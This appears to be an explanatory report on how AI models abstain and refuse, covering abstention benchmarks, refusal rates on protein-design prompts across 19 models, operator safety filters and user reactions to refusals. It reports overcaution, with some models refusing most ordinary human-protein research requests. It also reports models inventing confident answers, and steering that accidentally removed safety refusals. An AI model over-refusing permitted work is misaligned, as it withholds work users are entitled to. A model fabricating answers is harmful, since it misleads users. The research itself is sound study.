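The link between accuracy and abstention also varied. Models that solved more maths problems abstained more often when a problem was incomplete, but models that were more accurate on questions about current facts abstained less often when the answer was out of date.

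Some of this variation may come from the labels. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that benchmarks like this one assign each question the same category for every model. But whether a fact is out of date depends on when a model's training ended, so a newer model could lose credit for answering correctly.

Newer models are much better at some kinds of abstention. *SAGE-QA* (2026) tested models on SQuAD 2.0, which includes questions that the accompanying passage doesn't answer. Leading commercial models answered 8.5% to 11.3% of these questions, compared with 29% to 51% for open models without extra training.

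A model can respond well when evidence is missing but still respond poorly when a question is unclear. *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026) reports scores for replies in conversations based on supplied documents. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.79 on unanswerable questions but 0.34 on underspecified ones. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.32 on underspecified questions. Qwen2.5-32B matched Claude on answerable questions but scored only 0.24 on unanswerable ones, because it often invented an answer.

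Model rankings can be steadier within one kind of unanswerable question. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) tested models on matching questions to a pool of answers with some of the correct ones removed. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the fewest false answers on all six benchmarks, but its false-answer rate varied from 17% on one to 54% on another.

### What a comparison between models can show

A correlation between two kinds of refusal across models can come from their developers. Suppose that each model's refusal rate for privacy is the developer's general caution plus an adjustment for privacy, and its rate for weapons is the same caution plus an independent adjustment for weapons. If caution has a standard deviation of $s_c$ and each adjustment has a standard deviation of $s_a$, the correlation between the two rates is

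$$r = \frac{s_c^2}{s_c^2 + s_a^2}.$$

With $s_c = 20$ percentage points and $s_a = 10$, the correlation is 0.8, about as high as the one between direct requests and scenarios. The correlation in this example can be this high even if every developer has two completely separate controls, because cautious companies turn both up.

A low correlation doesn't prove that controls are separate either. Copyright results would differ from the rest even if one mechanism governed every refusal, because models have memorised different texts.

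Changes to a single model are better evidence. Kirichenko and colleagues tested versions of Tülu 3, an open model whose developers published a copy from each stage of fine-tuning. The first two stages increased abstention in most scenarios but reduced it when the context lacked a necessary detail. A single tendency to abstain can't explain changes in opposite directions. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training data contained few questions with missing context. If so, this would be another case where the data had too few examples to teach the model which questions to decline.

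Training models to reason at length before answering reduced abstention more broadly. The average fell from 66% to 46% in a version of Llama 3.3 70B and from 71% to 43% in a version of Qwen 2.5 32B. The drop is avoidable. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that reasoning models abstained better on underspecified tasks when they were rewarded for reasoning efficiently.

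Interventions can also reveal links between refusals from ignorance and refusals for safety that comparing released models would miss. When Lim and colleagues steered models away from abstaining, the models stopped refusing 72% to 100% of harmful prompts. The steering direction had been computed from harmless questions, so an operator who used it only to get more answers could remove safety refusals by accident.

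*AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reports the opposite change. After Qwen3-4B was trained on a single example to abstain more appropriately, its refusals of harmful requests went from 93.8% to 98.4%. Those percentages fit 60 and 63 requests out of 64, so the rise could easily be chance. The two results are compatible, since one method reduced abstention by steering and the other improved it by training, and turning a control up might be safe even if turning it down is dangerous.

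### Biology requests across 19 models

Refusals can vary widely even when only one reason is involved. Weidener and colleagues wrote their 141 protein-design prompts in groups of three, keeping the task the same within each of the 47 groups and changing the target. For example, the three prompts might each ask for a protein that binds to a different target: a human growth-factor receptor, a tuberculosis protein, or a bacterial toxin. Each model received every prompt five times.

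Strict refusal rates, which don't count partial help as a refusal, ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6. The table shows the percentage of prompts that seven of the models refused. The last column comes from a separate set of 15 prompts that openly ask for something harmful.

| Model | Human protein | Dangerous pathogen | Toxin or restricted organism | Openly harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
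| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5 | 97.0 | 95.3 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6 | 96.2 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9 | 51.9 | 87.7 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3 | 91.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0 | 54.0 | 81.7 | 100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8 | 2.6 | 17.0 | 96.0 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

The models' ranking by refusal rate changes from column to column. GPT-5.5 refused more of the human-protein requests than Claude Opus 4.6 did, but fewer of those about pathogens and toxins. Eight of the 19 models refused at least 95% of the openly harmful prompts, and those eight refused between 3% and 92% of the human-protein requests. A model can therefore refuse nearly all openly harmful prompts while refusing few requests about ordinary research.

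Weidener's team measures this by subtracting the first column from the third. Grok 4.20 scores 0.79, and Kimi K2.6 scores 0.04 because it refuses nearly everything. A higher score is better only if a model should refuse the requests in the third column, which is debatable because a protein that binds to a toxin could be a treatment for poisoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores only 0.13 because it engages with most of the third-column requests, but it refuses nearly all the openly harmful ones.

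Refusals also depended on the task. For human proteins, the four Anthropic models in the study together refused 10% of requests to predict a protein's structure and 84% of requests to design an enzyme. For dangerous pathogens, they refused 35% of requests to write analysis scripts and all requests of every other kind. GPT-5.5, by contrast, refused 97% of scripting requests across all targets but 57% of requests about structure. A single setting for "biology" would hide these differences, though an operator might want to change some and keep others.

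The paper also reports that DeepSeek R1 tended to refuse different prompts than the Anthropic models did, with correlations of −0.23 to −0.33. But R1's strict refusal rate was only 0.3%, so that comparison may depend mainly on blank or off-topic replies, which some of the paper's counts include.

Refusals of human-protein requests more than doubled between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Of 703 matched attempts, the newer version refused 112 that the older one had not, and the reverse happened once. Opus 4.6 already refused every toxin request, so that rate couldn't rise. All the prompts concern protein design, so the study can't show whether the change also affected refusals for other reasons.

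The study also cannot show whether the model itself changed. All of the Anthropic models' refusals of the openly harmful prompts were blocks by a content filter, not replies from the model. The study therefore measures the whole service, and a new filter setting could have caused the difference between the two versions.

### Filters and other controls for operators

*UniSAFE* (2026), a safety test for models that handle images and text, distinguishes system-level refusals, which are blocks by the surrounding software, from model-level refusals, which the model writes itself. Most per-category controls that companies sell are at the system level.

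According to Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*, developers who use the company's models through the Gemini API can set a blocking threshold for each of four categories: harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. Google's *Safety settings* gives the example of a video game developer who allows more dangerous content in dialogue. If a developer sets hate speech to "Block few", the filter blocks only text it rates as highly likely to be hate speech.

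These filters are off by default, because Google considers the model safe enough for most uses without them. An operator therefore can't remove a refusal at the default setting by loosening a filter. The refusal must come from the model itself or from the protections operators can't switch off, which cover severe harms such as child exploitation.

On Google's cloud platform, a fixed filter also blocks personally identifiable information, according to Google's *Safety and content filters*. If an operator there wanted a chatbot to give out the mayor's phone number, the filter might block the reply even if the model did not refuse.

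The categories are a product decision, and Google has changed them. Its *Safety settings* for the older PaLM API had six adjustable categories, including "medical" and "violent", which are not among the current four. All the adjustable categories, old and new, concern should-not reasons. A filter can block a reply, but it can't supply a missing fact or make a model label its guesses.

Each category has its own threshold, so changing one should have little effect on what the filters block in the others. Google's documentation reports no test of this, or of whether changing a threshold affects the model's own refusals.

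Microsoft's Azure has similar filters for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm. OpenAI and Anthropic publish rules that let operators change some of their models' default behaviours through written instructions. These instructions act on the model itself, so they can also change refusals they weren't meant to affect, as in the image-model experiments, where an instruction about safety increased refusals of harmless questions.

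Some companies also relax refusals for customers whose work they have checked, such as security researchers. Whether this affects other kinds of refusal depends on how the company does it. Removing a filter leaves the model unchanged, but giving these customers a differently trained model could also change how it handles questions it can't answer.

Instructions may have little effect when a filter makes the decision. Weidener's team tested four variations of the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) on five models, using 36 of the protein-design prompts. In one variation, they described the user as a qualified researcher doing approved work. In another, they told the model to refuse when in doubt. The two Anthropic models refused every request about pathogens, toxins and restricted organisms under all four variations, while their refusal rates for human-protein requests varied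 by 17 and 20 percentage points. The overall refusal rates of the other three models varied by 27 to 87 points, mostly because of the instruction to refuse when in doubt.

### How users react to different reasons

The reason for a refusal also matters to users. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, studied nearly 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people send one prompt to two models and choose the better reply or declare a tie. Pasch labelled 3,500 replies by hand, then trained a classifier on them to sort the rest, with about 88% accuracy.

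The classifier separated ethical refusals from technical ones, a division close to the one between should-not and cannot refusals.

| Reply | Number | Wins | Wins against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 87,054 | 36% | – |
| Technical refusal | 3,202 | 16% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 2,655 | 8% | 4% |

Users penalised both kinds of refusal heavily, but ethical refusals more than technical ones. After Pasch adjusted for the models involved, the length of the replies and their similarity to the prompt, ethical refusals still won about 37 percentage points less often than ordinary answers, and technical refusals 21 points less often.

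The labels follow the reason each reply stated, and any reply that gave both ethical and technical reasons counted as ethical. The technical group combines missing tools, missing knowledge and missing context. Users might well accept a request for a missing detail more readily than an admission of ignorance, but these figures don't separate the two.

Reactions to ethical refusals also varied. A moderation tool flagged only 30% of the prompts that led to them. These refusals won 11% of the time on flagged prompts and 7% on the rest, which included jokes and questions about cheating in video games. They won 15% of the time on requests for help with illegal activities. Longer ethical refusals won more often, while length made no clear difference for technical ones. An operator could therefore make some refusals less annoying by rewording them, without changing how often the model refuses.

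The reactions might be different today. According to Li and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic models released in early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, and by early 2026 the figure had fallen to 0–4%.

These votes measure what users liked, which isn't always what a model should have done. Someone who asks about the price of bread in a Welsh village in 1911 may prefer a confident made-up price to an admission that the model doesn't know, because the made-up price looks like an answer and is hard to check. An operator who adjusted refusals to win more votes could therefore end up with a model that guesses more.
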